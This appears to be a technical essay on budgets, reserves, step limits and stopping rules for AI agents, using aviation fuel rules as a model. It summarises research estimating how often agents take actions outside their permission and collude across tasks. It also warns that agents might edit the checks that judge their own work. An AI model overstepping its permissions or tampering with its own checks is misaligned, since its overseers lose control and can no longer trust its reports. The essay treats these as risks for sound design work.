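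In software, unlike in aviation, a developer can often remove the V1 problem. Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the debit and the credit are in one transaction, the agent can stop at any moment without harm. Developers should group changes this way where possible and write a V1 rule only for the rest. That rule will be less exact than the pilot's, because manufacturers measure an aircraft's stopping distance and nobody has made comparable measurements for most agent tasks.

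### Final reserve fuel and the part of the budget kept back

The basic European fuel scheme includes fuel for taxiing, for the trip, for flying from a failed approach to another airport, and for unforeseen events (contingency fuel), with the final reserve as the last portion. Contingency fuel is 5 per cent of the trip fuel or enough for five minutes of circling at 1,500 ft, whichever is more.

The CAA's *NCC.OP.131 Fuel scheme*, a British rule for private operators of complex aircraft, requires turbine-engined aeroplanes to keep a final reserve of enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 ft above the airport, at the weight expected on arrival. Piston-engined aeroplanes need 45 minutes on instrument flights. The general American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.167 Fuel requirements for flight in IFR conditions*, requires enough fuel to reach the destination, continue to an alternate airport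 unless an exception applies, and then fly for another 45 minutes at normal cruising speed.

The reserve is not spare fuel. EASA's *Draft Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025), which is guidance and not law, defines a safe landing as one at an adequate airport, within the normal procedures and minimums, with the final reserve still on board. A crew that lands with 20 minutes of fuel has not made a safe landing in this sense, even if nothing goes wrong. The manual sets out four steps as fuel runs down:

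1. The crew checks the fuel at least every 60 minutes and compares actual with planned consumption.
2. If too little may remain at the destination, the crew asks a reliable source about delays.
3. The crew declares "MINIMUM FUEL" when it has committed to one airport and any change in its clearance may mean landing with less than the reserve.
4. The crew declares a fuel emergency when it calculates that it will land with less than the reserve even at the nearest adequate airport.

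In an example from CAA's *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.185 Fuel scheme*, a crew arrives with 62 minutes of fuel, made up of 7 minutes of contingency fuel, 25 minutes for the alternate airport and the 30-minute reserve. Air traffic control tells the crew to expect a 25-minute delay. The weather and the aircraft are good enough to use the alternate's fuel for waiting, so the crew enters the holding pattern. After about seven minutes it can no longer divert with the reserve intact, and it declares minimum fuel. If the delay is no longer than expected, the crew leaves the holding pattern with 37 minutes of fuel, 7 above the reserve.

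A crew declares minimum fuel to warn controllers that another delay could cause an emergency, but the declaration gives the flight no priority. The procedure changes at the reserve, because after an emergency call the crew may consider any landing place, including military airfields and closed runways, and may break ordinary rules when safety requires it.

An agent's reserve would be a part of the budget that the harness withholds from ordinary work. When only the reserve is left, the harness removes the ordinary tools and keeps only those for undoing changes and writing a handover, a short record of what the agent did and where it stopped. The dollar cap in Anthropic's kit ends the run when the money is gone, which is equivalent to running out of fuel, so the developer has to add a lower limit to create a reserve.

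Two smaller fuel checks are also worth copying. EASA recommends adding the fuel used to the fuel remaining and comparing the sum with the amount at departure, because a difference may reveal a leak. A developer can similarly compare the harness's count of spending with the model company's bill, since a gap may reveal subagents whose spending the harness missed. The second check compares the fuel used with the amount planned for that point in the flight. An agent that has used 40 per cent of its budget when the plan allowed 20 per cent may be in trouble, even if it is far from any cap.

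Unlike an aircraft's fuel supply, a budget cap can be raised in seconds, so a spending limit protects the task only if its owner treats it as fixed. A budget reserve also covers less than a fuel reserve. Thirty minutes of fuel is enough to land an aircraft in nearly any ordinary case, but the budget needed to undo an agent's work depends on how much the agent has changed.

### The decision point and the smaller destination

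European airlines may carry less contingency fuel if they use a procedure that suits agents unusually well. The crew plans to fly to the intended airport but also chooses a second airport where it can refuel and a decision point on the route. The aircraft must leave with enough fuel to reach the second airport with all the standard reserves.

The flight may continue past the decision point only if it has enough fuel on board for the rest of the trip, 5 per cent of that amount, the alternate airport, the final reserve and any additional or extra fuel that the plan requires. If the rest of the trip needs 10,000 kg, the alternate 1,500 kg and the reserve 1,200 kg, the threshold is 13,200 kg. With 13,000 kg on board, the crew diverts to refuel unless it can make a new plan that meets all the rules. According to EASA, the airline risks only the cost of the diversion.

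An agent's equivalent of the alternate airport is a smaller result that is complete in itself. An agent translating a twelve-chapter manual might deliver six checked chapters and stop. The developer has to define that smaller result before the run. Otherwise the harness can only continue or abandon everything, and someone will have to work out from the log which pieces are usable.

### The missed-approach route and a tested way back

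Airlines load the fuel for a diversion before the flight leaves. EASA requires this fuel to cover the complete missed approach, the climb to cruising height, the flight to the alternate airport and a landing there. Under the draft manual, the plan must also provide two safe landing options until the aircraft reaches the destination, and the commander must always keep at least one of them.

An agent's equivalent of a missed-approach route is a tested way back to a known good state. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a program's files, can usually restore the code, but it cannot recall an email or a payment. A backup can restore a database, but restoring a morning backup at noon loses every order placed in between. The agent's way back therefore gets worse as the run goes on, while a missed-approach route stays as safe as when designers surveyed it, provided the pilot starts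 it from the right height.

Rehearsal matters because people rarely use fallback procedures in ordinary work, and airline crews already get too little practice at going around. A restore script that has never run is probably less reliable than a pilot's go-around skills. The harness can test the script on a copy before every risky task, with few resources.

### What agent frameworks supply

Frameworks, the kits from which developers build harnesses, mostly provide caps and pauses. Anthropic's caps are optional, but some other frameworks set one by default. In 2025, the default cap was 10 turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 25 steps in LangGraph, an open-source framework. A run that reached its cap ended with an error that the developer's program had to handle. These defaults change between versions, so a developer who depends on a limit should set it explicitly.

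LangGraph can also pause before a named step until a person responds, which is close to a decision height. A developer can add a timeout in the program that starts the agent. A cap, a pause and a timeout still leave out several flight rules, so the developer has to write the start conditions for the particular task, the protected reserve, the smaller result and the stage that must run to its end.

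### Driverless cars, which already have preset minimums

Makers of driverless cars had to solve much of this earlier. Their standard vocabulary comes from J3016, a document by the engineers' association SAE International. Each driving system has an "operational design domain", the conditions it was designed for, which may include certain districts, hours, weather and types of road. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The design domain corresponds to weather minimums, and the minimal risk condition has the role of the missed approach.

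A missed approach takes the aircraft away from the ground and other traffic, but a car that stops may block the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions and added to the jams. Waymo suspended the service. It later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some cars had also asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests had piled up.

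A rule that works at one dark junction can fail when every junction is dark at once. Waiting was the cautious choice for each car, but it made the streets worse for everyone else. An agent causes similar trouble if it halts while holding a database lock, which keeps other programs from changing the same data. To stop safely, it has to release the lock.

### A full example: an agent that migrates a live database

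Suppose an online shop keeps each customer's address in a column of its orders table, and its engineers want to move the addresses into a separate table. The orders table has 4 million rows, and the shop must keep selling during the move. A coding agent will start the work at 01:00 on a quiet night. The figures are invented for illustration.

The migration has five stages:

1. The agent creates the new table and changes the shop's program so that it writes every new address to both places.
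2. A script copies the old addresses in batches of 10,000 rows, 400 batches in all.
3. Another script compares the two sets.
4. The shop starts reading addresses from the new table but keeps writing to both.
5. The shop stops writing to the old column. It runs on eight servers, and a script changes them one after another in about two minutes.

The agent can reverse the first four stages without losing anything, because the old column stays current. Once the first server stops writing to the old column in the fifth stage, that column begins to miss addresses, and going back to it would lose them. The change to the first server is therefore the migration's V1, because going back is safer before it and finishing is safer after it. An engineer, not the agent, deletes the old column a week later.

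The budget is $30. The plan allows $20 for the five stages and $3 for surprises. The harness withholds the other $7: $5 for undoing the work (a little more than the rehearsal cost), $1 for the handover and $1 for the response that overshoots the limit. The developer writes the following page before the run. The harness performs every test and counts a missing reading as a failure.

| Point | Test | Threshold | Default if it fails |
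|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Backup | Less than an hour old and restored on a test machine | Do not start |
| Start | Rehearsal on a copy | Migration and way back both completed | Do not start |
| Start | Free disk space | Twice the size of the orders table | Do not start |
| Start | Shop's error rate | Under 0.1 per cent for 30 minutes | Do not start |
| Before copying | 100 trial orders | Same address in both places | Undo stage 1 and end |
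| After each batch | Copied rows | No mismatch | Pause, allow one repair, then take the smaller result |
| After each batch | Shop's response time | Under 300 milliseconds | Pause five minutes, retry once, then take the smaller result |
| Before reading from the new table | All 4 million rows | No mismatch | Keep reading the old column |
| Before the first server changes | Error rate over 60 minutes of reading from the new table | No higher than before | Return to reading the old column |
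| Before the first server changes | Time | No later than 04:30 | Return to reading the old column |
| After the first server changes | New table's response to writes | No refusals | Write to both places again and copy the missing addresses back |
| Every checkpoint up to the first server change | Money left | Cost of the remaining plan plus $7 | Take the smaller result |

The smaller result is an up-to-date new table that the shop does not yet read. Customers notice nothing, and the engineers can finish on another night.

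Suppose the copying starts at 01:20. At 02:05, after 300 batches, the harness finds 37 addresses cut short because the new table's field is too narrow, and it pauses the copying. The agent widens the field and recopies the damaged rows, and the comparison passes. The repair cost $4, which brings the agent's spending to $15 where the plan allowed $11. The agent has $15 left, but the remaining stages need $9 and the harness must withhold $7, a total of $16, so the harness takes the smaller result. The copying script finishes without the model, which costs almost nothing, and the agent writes its handover.

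With only a $30 spending cap, the agent would have carried on and quite possibly finished for $24, in which case the reserve caused an unnecessary stop. But a second fault as expensive as the first would have raised spending to $28, leaving $2 for a retreat that costs about $5. The developer accepts some unnecessary stops so that the agent is never unable to pay for a retreat, much as an airline accepts an occasional refuelling stop.

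The fifth stage also shows why the developer should put a stage that must not stop partway into a script. If the model changed each server in a separate turn, a turn cap could end the run after the third. Three servers would then write only to the new table and five to both, so the old column would look current but be out of date. An engineer who switched back to it the next morning would lose addresses without warning. A script makes all eight changes in one turn, so the turn cap cannot interrupt them. The harness also has to suspend its timeout for the two minutes this takes.

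### Where the comparison breaks

A decision height of 200 ft is meaningful because everything below it is nearly identical on each instrument approach. The runway does not move, designers have surveyed the obstacles, and crews fly the same path thousands of times. Agent tasks vary, and most have no natural equivalent of height. The list for the address migration would be of little use to an agent investigating a fault or writing a report, and even another migration would need different thresholds.

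Agents are also usually under less time pressure than flight crews. An aircraft burns fuel while the crew thinks, so it can't simply wait. An agent can usually pause for hours without harm, provided it holds no locks and nothing around it changes. One reason for a fixed decision height is that people reason badly in the last few seconds, and this reason is much weaker for software that can pause. Pausing also allows an owner who is awake at 02:05 to add $2 to the migration's budget, which may be the sensible choice.

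The sensors beside the runway are also independent of the pilot, whereas an agent often produces the evidence that the harness checks. So in the migration, the developer has to write the comparison script, or at least keep the agent from editing it.

An agent may receive a different task every day and still take the same few dangerous actions, such as deleting data, spending money, publishing text or changing who has access to a system. A developer can give the tool for each action its own checkpoint, required evidence and way back, which then apply in any task that uses the tool. The start conditions, the reserve and the smaller result depend on the job, so somebody still has to write them each time.

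## How large should a budget or step limit be?

A developer setting a real budget, unlike the $30 in the migration example, can base it on the value of the task, the harm the agent might do on each attempt, or the length of similar runs. These methods can give very different answers for the same task. Before choosing among them, the developer needs an enforced cap, which many agent projects have lacked.

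### Runs without a working cap

The fullest record of runaway spending is Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues faults that users and maintainers reported in 21 open-source agent projects. Khan searched the GitHub issue pages of popular projects for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit", and found 110 entries. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns in live use between 2023 and 2026. The others are 28 admissions by maintainers that a limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for a limit and 5 borderline cases.

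Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats a failing call | 27 | 12 |
| Costs missing or hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Each request carries more and more text | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 | 5 |
| No overall budget limit, or a broken one | 12 | 6 |
| Sub-agents overspend a shared budget | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
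| Images and other media inflate requests | 6 | 2 |

These counts are rough. A second person sorted the entries independently and agreed closely with Khan on which were confirmed overruns, but only moderately on the causes.

The largest loss was about $2,150, by one user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the step that summarises a long history got stuck in a loop. In a third case, a helper that records the agent's actions used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Khan argues that a working cap would have limited the damage in all eight groups, whatever triggered the spending. That is probably too strong for the second group, because a cap relies on the harness's own count of spending, and a harness that undercounts will stop too late.

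The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for issue pages that already mentioned budget trouble and left out closed products. Khan also took 20 popular projects without looking for budget terms and found similar reports in 12 of them. That figure counts projects with at least one report, so it doesn't measure how often runs go over budget. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but people rarely report overruns that never happened.

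### Reserving the money before the call

Other tools also let agents spend past a cap, as Anthropic's does. Khan tested five tools on the same task, in which an agent keeps retrying, with a cap of two cents. Three of the tools limited the number of steps, and two added up dollars after each call. All five overspent in all 30 trials. The trials used a setting that makes a model's output almost identical each time, so they amount to little more than one observation per tool. The cause is still clear, though. The dollar counters allowed the call that broke the cap, and the step limits did not account for price. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under the step limits reached nearly 14 times the cap.

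The remedy is to reserve the money first:

1. The harness estimates the most that the call could cost, from the size of the request and the maximum length of the response.
2. It subtracts this amount from the remaining budget. If too little remains, it refuses the call.
3. When the response arrives, the harness replaces the estimate with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

Suppose an agent has $0.25 left in its budget, and the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A request of 30,000 tokens costs $0.09, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens costs up to $0.06, so the harness reserves $0.15. The response is 1,000 tokens long and costs $0.015, so the harness returns the unused $0.045 to the budget, leaving $0.145. It then blocks a second call of the same kind because it cannot reserve another $0.15, even though that call would probably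 have cost only $0.105.

Khan's version of this method never exceeded the cap in the retry test or in 160 further trials with more varied output. However, it leaves some of the budget unspent, because with Khan's default estimate the harness reserves four to six times the actual cost of a typical call. In a trial of 40 small tasks under a five-cent cap, the harness allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and the agent spent 4.04 cents. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the remainder would have paid for about five more. This matters very little on a $30 budget with calls costing a few cents each, because the harness returns the surplus after every call and only the last few calls are affected.

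The harness can make the estimate more accurate by asking the model provider to count the tokens before each call. It then reserves at most about 10 per cent too much, but each call takes one or two seconds longer.

Reservation fails if the estimate is too low. This is mainly a problem with reasoning models, which produce hidden reasoning before the answer. Providers charge for that reasoning, but the limit on the response may not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own reasoning limits and using reservation as a second defence.

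### Several agents on one budget

Parallel sub-agents can overspend even when each checks the budget before it acts. Khan showed this with three sub-agents sharing a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent estimated that its call would cost 31 units, saw 60 available and went ahead. Each call actually cost 23 units, so the three spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials because none of the sub-agents recorded its spending until its call finished.

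Khan then tried two ways to prevent it. In the first, the harness let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve units. One sub-agent reserved 31 units, and the harness refused the other two because only 29 were left. Total spending was 23 units. In the second, the harness gave each sub-agent a separate budget of 20 units. Each needed to reserve 31, so the harness refused all three and no work was done. With a total of 100 units, each received 33 and all three finished, again for 69 units.

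A developer who divides a budget has to make each share large enough for at least one call at its estimated price, and preferably for a whole piece of work. Sharing one pool wastes less money but lets a fast sub-agent take most of it. In a later trial, four sub-agents shared a five-cent pool, and one made 11 calls while another made 2. Khan's contribution is a way to write the budget in the programming language Rust so that a program will not compile if two sub-agents spend the same share. An ordinary counter works equally well if the programmer remembers to lock it.

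### What the next step is worth

With a reliable cap in place, the developer can ask where to set it. Suppose that finishing the task is worth V dollars and the next step costs c dollars. If s is the chance that the next step completes the task, the step earns s × V on average, and it is worth taking as long as

s × V > c.

For a task worth $20 and steps that cost $0.50 each, the run should end when s drops below 0.50 / 20, or 2.5 per cent.

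This comparison is enough if s can only fall as the run continues. Once a step is no longer worth its cost, no later step will be either, so the agent gains nothing by continuing. The money already spent doesn't matter. On a task worth $20, an agent that has spent $15 should continue if the next $0.50 has a 5 per cent chance of finishing the job, and an agent that has spent $2 should stop if the chance is 1 per cent.

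The developer rarely knows whether a task is possible, which is one reason to expect s to fall. Suppose that half of all tasks are impossible, and that on the other half each step has a 10 per cent chance of success. At the start, s is 5 per cent. Each failed step makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After 10 failures, the chance that it is possible has fallen from 50 to 26 per cent, so s is about 2.6 per cent and the eleventh step is just worth taking. After 11 failures, s is 2.4 per cent and the agent should stop, having spent $5.50.

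By the stopping point, the agent has finished 69 per cent of the possible tasks. The other 31 per cent are false stops, runs that would eventually have succeeded. Nobody can tell them apart from the impossible tasks, and continuing both kinds would use more resources than the extra successes are worth. So the limit isn't necessarily too low just because some stopped runs would have succeeded.

The assumption that s only falls is wrong at the start of many runs. A coding agent has to read several files before it can repair anything, so its first step has almost no chance of finishing the task, and applying the rule strictly would stop it at once. In that case the developer should compare the cost of a whole block of steps with its expected value. Ten steps that cost $5 and have a 60 per cent chance of finishing a task worth $20 earn $12 on average, so they are worth starting.

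Steps also get more expensive as the history grows. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 50 turns sends about 2.6 million tokens of input and a run of 100 turns sends about 10 million. Model companies usually charge much less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the increase but doesn't remove it. If the step cost in the example rose from $0.50 to $1, the agent would need a 5 per cent chance to justify continuing.

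The value of a finished task is often hard to state. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 recorded runs of coding agents. They write the same trade-off as the value of a solved task minus the cost of the run, but they don't choose a single value and instead report costs and success rates separately. They also tried to estimate the chances of success from signs in the run, such as how often the agent had changed its code and whether its tests had passed. The method did not meet all three targets they had set in advance, which were to save at least 15 per cent of the cost, lose no more than one percentage point of solved tasks, and beat the best simple rule. So the formula is a good guide to what a developer should estimate, but there is little evidence yet that anyone can estimate s well enough to apply it step by step.

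### How many attempts a risk tolerance allows

The value rule leaves out harm. A task may be worth another 50 cents of effort and still give the agent one more chance to write to a database it should not touch. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a model for this risk. On each attempt, one of four things happens:

- The agent completes the task within its permission, with chance s.
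- It makes a safe stop, with chance g. This means that it declares the task infeasible or hands it over, and does nothing further.
- It takes an action outside its permission and the action has an effect, with chance e.
- Otherwise, the run continues to the next attempt.

The chance that a run ends on any given attempt is h = s + g + e. The run reaches attempt t only if the earlier attempts didn't end it, which has a chance of (1 − h)^(t − 1). Multiplying this by e gives the chance of an out-of-scope action on attempt t, and adding up K attempts gives the chance that one happens within the limit:

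F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

If the developer can tolerate a chance of ε, the limit is the largest whole number K that does not exceed

ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h).

Take s = 0.05, g = 0.03 and e = 0.002, so that h = 0.082, and a tolerance of 1 per cent. The formula gives 6.17, so the limit is 6 attempts. This is what happens to runs under that limit and some others:

| Limit | Completed | Safe stop | Out-of-scope action | Still running at the limit |
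|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attempts | 13.8% | 8.3% | 0.55% | 77.4% |
| 6 attempts | 24.5% | 14.7% | 0.98% | 59.8% |
| 12 attempts | 39.1% | 23.5% | 1.57% | 35.8% |
| No limit | 61.0% | 36.6% | 2.44% | 0% |

With a limit of six attempts, only about 24 per cent of runs finish. The limit also doesn't make the work safer per completed task. Every row has 25 completions for each out-of-scope action, because s is 25 times e. If the developer restarts the unfinished runs for six more attempts, the totals are the same as for a limit of 12, so the limit has to count attempts across restarts to give any protection.

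Lowering e helps much more. With e = 0.0005, the chance of an out-of-scope action is 0.62 per cent even if the run has no limit, so a tolerance of 1 per cent requires no limit, and about 62 per cent of runs finish. Bouke splits e into the chance that the agent tries something outside its permission and the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Permissions that block three out of four such attempts would therefore lower e from 0.002 to 0.0005, even if the agent's behaviour did not improve.

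A developer who knows only e can use a simpler limit, because the total risk can't exceed e times the number of attempts. Dividing the tolerance by e gives 0.01 / 0.002, or 5 attempts, which is nearly the same as the exact answer. This shortcut still works if s and g change during the run, as long as e never rises above the figure used. It also works for impossible tasks, where s is zero. Without a limit, an out-of-scope action would be more likely on an impossible task (6.25 per cent in this example) than on the ordinary one (2.44 per cent), because the agent has fewer ways to finish.

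The formulas for F(K) and the limit both assume that s, g and e stay the same on every attempt. This is doubtful, because an agent that has failed several times may become more willing to try a forbidden route. Suppose that e starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 points with each attempt, while s and g stay as they were. The cumulative risk then passes 1 per cent on the fifth attempt, so the limit drops from 6 to 4, even though e starts at half its value in the constant case. When the chances change, the developer has to add up the risk attempt by attempt, using a separate estimate of e for each.

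According to Bouke, developers' figures imply that out-of-scope coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks the agents never solved as on tasks they solved. Hard tasks may lead agents to break rules more often on each attempt, or unsolved runs may just last longer and give agents more chances to break them. Only the first explanation would require the model's e to rise with difficulty.

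An estimate made under one limit may not hold under another, because an agent that knows how many attempts it has left may behave differently on the sixth of six than on the sixth of twenty. Developers who measure e under a limit of 20 should therefore measure it again after lowering the limit to 6. They should also define an attempt the same way throughout, as either a single turn or a complete try at the task, because chances measured for one don't apply to the other.

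Small chances take a lot of data to measure. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a developer needs about 1,500 independent attempts with no out-of-scope actions to be 95 per cent confident that e is no higher than 0.002, and about 6,000 for 0.0005. Published evaluations can't replace this testing, because Bouke found none that reported all the model's inputs.

The tolerance also has to cover every agent the developer runs. If ten agents work independently, each with a limit of 6, the chance that at least one acts outside its permission is about 9.4 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each agent's risk could be only about 0.1 per cent, which is less than the risk of a single attempt. The formula then gives a limit of zero, so the developer can only tighten the permissions, run fewer agents or accept more risk.

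### What happened when the budget stopped ending the runs

Raising a limit is the obvious response to runs that end unfinished. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can achieve. The experiment gave agents built on ten models a file with millions of similar items, such as product descriptions, and asked for an answer to each. The budget was 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with cheaper kinds of token counting for less. This was far too little to put every item to the model, so the agents had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a short program or a small trained model. Each model tried three tasks twice, for 60 runs in total.

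The harness ended 21 runs because they had used up their tokens, and eight of these had not delivered the required file. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and their instructions said that the harness would stop them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor its budget, then launched a script to label thousands of samples and soon ran out.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget, but the harness no longer ended runs that exceeded it. The overall result changed little. In the original set, 48 of 60 runs were clearly less accurate than the same model answering a sample of items one at a time. When the repeated runs replaced the old ones, the count was 47.

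But some agents improved a great deal. In detecting AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. One of its two original runs had scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.5, the score for submitting nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.500 to 0.800 on the same task, and its accuracy on extracting product details more than doubled. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from submitting any answer at all. Chance may also have contributed, because each average covers only two runs and the researchers didn't repeat the runs that had ended normally.

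This suggests that a reserve would have fixed many of the failed runs with fewer tokens than a larger budget. The harness could have required a complete but rough file early on, as the smaller result, and held back enough tokens to write it. A larger budget also would not have helped in the 39 runs that the agent ended itself. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misread a shortened display of the file, decided that it contained 49 items instead of millions, and finished with almost the entire budget unused.

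### Turn limits for coding agents

Researchers have tested step limits most directly in coding. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) first let agents work on 100 real software faults with no turn limit. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the median run took 52 turns, a quarter of the runs ended within 44 turns, and three quarters ended within 64. The average run cost $5.85. They then set the limit at a percentile of these lengths and reminded the agent at every turn how many turns were left.

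A limit at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24 to 68 per cent across three models and barely changed the number of faults they fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed about 3 per cent more, but on a base of 63 tasks that is only two or three tasks. A limit at the 25th percentile was too tight, and Gemini's success rate fell sharply. The best results came from a low first limit with one extension for unfinished runs, for example from the 25th percentile to the 50th. This saved a further 12 to 24 per cent, because the easy tasks never used the extension.

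Yang and colleagues found a much less favourable trade-off when they cut off recorded runs of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the same 75th-percentile limit. This reduced the cost by 13 to 21 per cent but lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points. Since such a limit stops about a quarter of the runs, between about a third and two thirds of the stopped runs would have succeeded. When the harness submitted the unfinished code instead of discarding it, the loss shrank to at most 4.3 points.

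The reminder most likely explains the difference. Gao and Peng's agents knew that time was short and could hurry, but the agents in the recordings did not know a limit existed. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports a similar experience with agents limited to 120 commands, which tended to use all of them exploring and hand in nothing until the researchers showed them a running count. However, the models and harnesses also differed between these studies, and neither Gao and Peng nor Yang and colleagues tested the same agent under the same limit with and without a reminder. Showing the count takes very little effort, so developers may as well do it.

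Developers can use the value rule to decide whether such a limit is worth setting. Suppose an unlimited run costs $5.85, as with Claude 4 Sonnet, and a solved task is worth $20. On Yang and colleagues' figures, the limit saves between $0.76 and $1.23 per run and loses between $1.60 and $3.20 in solved tasks, so it costs more than it saves. Even with the most favorable of these figures, the limit saves money overall only when a solved task is worth less than about $15. On Gao and Peng's figures, the limit saves at least $1.40 per run and loses almost nothing. This example mixes one model's costs with another's losses, so it only shows how the calculation works. Developers would need figures from their own agents.

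Low limits can also distort comparisons. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports an experiment on five coding tasks with a limit of 60 turns, well above the median for any of them. The limit cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them succeeded when the researchers repeated them with a limit of 120. The tasks were fairly easy, with success rates above 86 per cent, so almost any run with enough turns would succeed. The limit affected agents with brief instructions most, because they needed more turns, and it would have made brief instructions look worse than they were.

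A step limit also roughly limits spending. *TurnCost* (2026) reports that, for the two models and two harnesses it studied, the number of turns explains 84 per cent of the variation in the cost of coding runs, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the size of the tool results explains 4 per cent. In Khan's test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap, which shows how poorly they can control spending when the developer changes to a model with longer or more expensive responses. Setting both limits is sensible, but one of them may have no effect. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models edit programs over several rounds, each round had a limit of 30 turns and $1. Agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often ran out of turns.

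The run lengths also show where the risk formula goes wrong. If a run had the same chance of ending on every turn and a median length of 52 turns, a quarter of runs would end within 22 turns and a quarter would last longer than 104. For Claude 4 Sonnet, Gao and Peng found that those quartiles were 44 and 64 turns. Few runs end early, and then many end within a narrow range of turns. One average chance of success will therefore mislead developers who set limits in turns, so they need a separate estimate for each stage of the run.

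Evidence of success may be a better reason to stop than a step count. In one harness, Yang and colleagues' main model ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, which accounted for 42 per cent of the cost of those runs. In 80 to 87 per cent of cases, it then submitted the same code it had when the tests first passed. A rule that ended the run once the tests had passed twice on unchanged code saved 23 per cent of the cost and lost about one percentage point of solved tasks. If a run costs $5.85 and a solved task is worth $20, the rule saves about $1.33 per run and loses $0.20. Yang and colleagues couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points, but the rule would still be worthwhile unless the loss reached nearly seven.

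The same rule did worse in a second harness, where it lost 2.8 points because the agent more often changed its code after the tests had passed. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early improved the results because later changes broke more code than they fixed. The rule rarely applied to models that seldom ran the project's tests successfully. A developer can use ordinary logs to find out how often the rule would end a run and how often the code would have changed afterwards, but needs a separate test of correctness to find out whether those changes help.

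Another signal is the record of earlier runs, which a method described in *EET* (2026) uses to end runs early. With GPT-5-mini and a coding agent called Agentless, the method cut the total cost from $13.77 to $6.18 while the share of solved tasks rose from 33.2 to 41.0 per cent. Stopping early by itself can solve more tasks only if the later work was doing damage, so the improvement may come from the agent learning from the records as well as from the shorter runs.

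Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfect stopping rule, based on knowing each run's outcome in advance, could save about 75 per cent of the cost for their main model in the first harness. Nearly half of that saving would come from immediately stopping the 30 per cent of runs that end in failure. A turn limit stops these runs only after the agent has used its full allowance, and it also cuts off runs that would have succeeded with more turns. To do better, the agent or the harness would have to recognise a failing run while it is still in progress.

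## Do agents notice in time that a run will fail?

The simplest way to detect a failing run is to send the model a question at a checkpoint, such as "can this task still succeed within the budget?", and end the run if the answer is no. The question can be used for any task and takes one extra request, but the check is reliable only if the model answers accurately.

### Replaying a run and asking at every turn

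In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such answers from five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. They first recorded each agent working without a budget limit, then replayed the recording turn by turn. After every turn except the last, they gave the same model the history so far, the budget and the amount already used. The model had to give a range for how much more the agent would use, or answer "impossible" if the agent could no longer finish within the budget. Because the run was already over, the researchers could compare each answer with the amount the agent actually used after that turn, and asking could not change the outcome.

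They used four environments:

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner cannot come out again, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The budget was 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1 consists of questions that take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench consists of faults in real software projects. Here the token budget was the median of each model's own runs.
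- Warehouse is a simulation based on a distributor's sales data. The agent orders stock and manages cash in two-week turns, under limits on time, storage and spending.

Each model did 128 runs in each environment except SWE-bench, where it did 64. A Warehouse run has no natural success or failure, so the researchers gave each run a cash target and limits after it finished, chosen so that half the runs met them.

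The first of their three measures scores the yes-or-no verdict by averaging one score for "can finish" and one for "impossible". Each score depends on how often the model is right when it gives that verdict and how many of the runs that fit the verdict it identifies. If half the runs can finish and half can't, a model that always gives the same answer scores 33 per cent. Opus and Sonnet scored exactly that on the first turn of Warehouse, so each probably gave the same answer every time.

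The second measure covers only "impossible" verdicts. The third scores the ranges on runs that succeeded. If a run still needs 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because its width equals the number of tokens needed, and a range of 1,100 to 1,300 scores zero because it doesn't include 1,000.

### Optimistic ranges and late alarms

No model was best on all three measures. On SWE-bench, Opus repaired the most faults (72 per cent), Gemini gave the best verdicts, and GPT-5.2's cost ranges most often contained the actual cost, though only 44 per cent of the time. How well a model did the work only weakly predicted how well it forecast (correlation about 0.35).

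Lin and colleagues report that in all 20 combinations of model and environment, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high, although one of their chart captions reads "most" rather than all. Within an environment, the weaker models were more optimistic.

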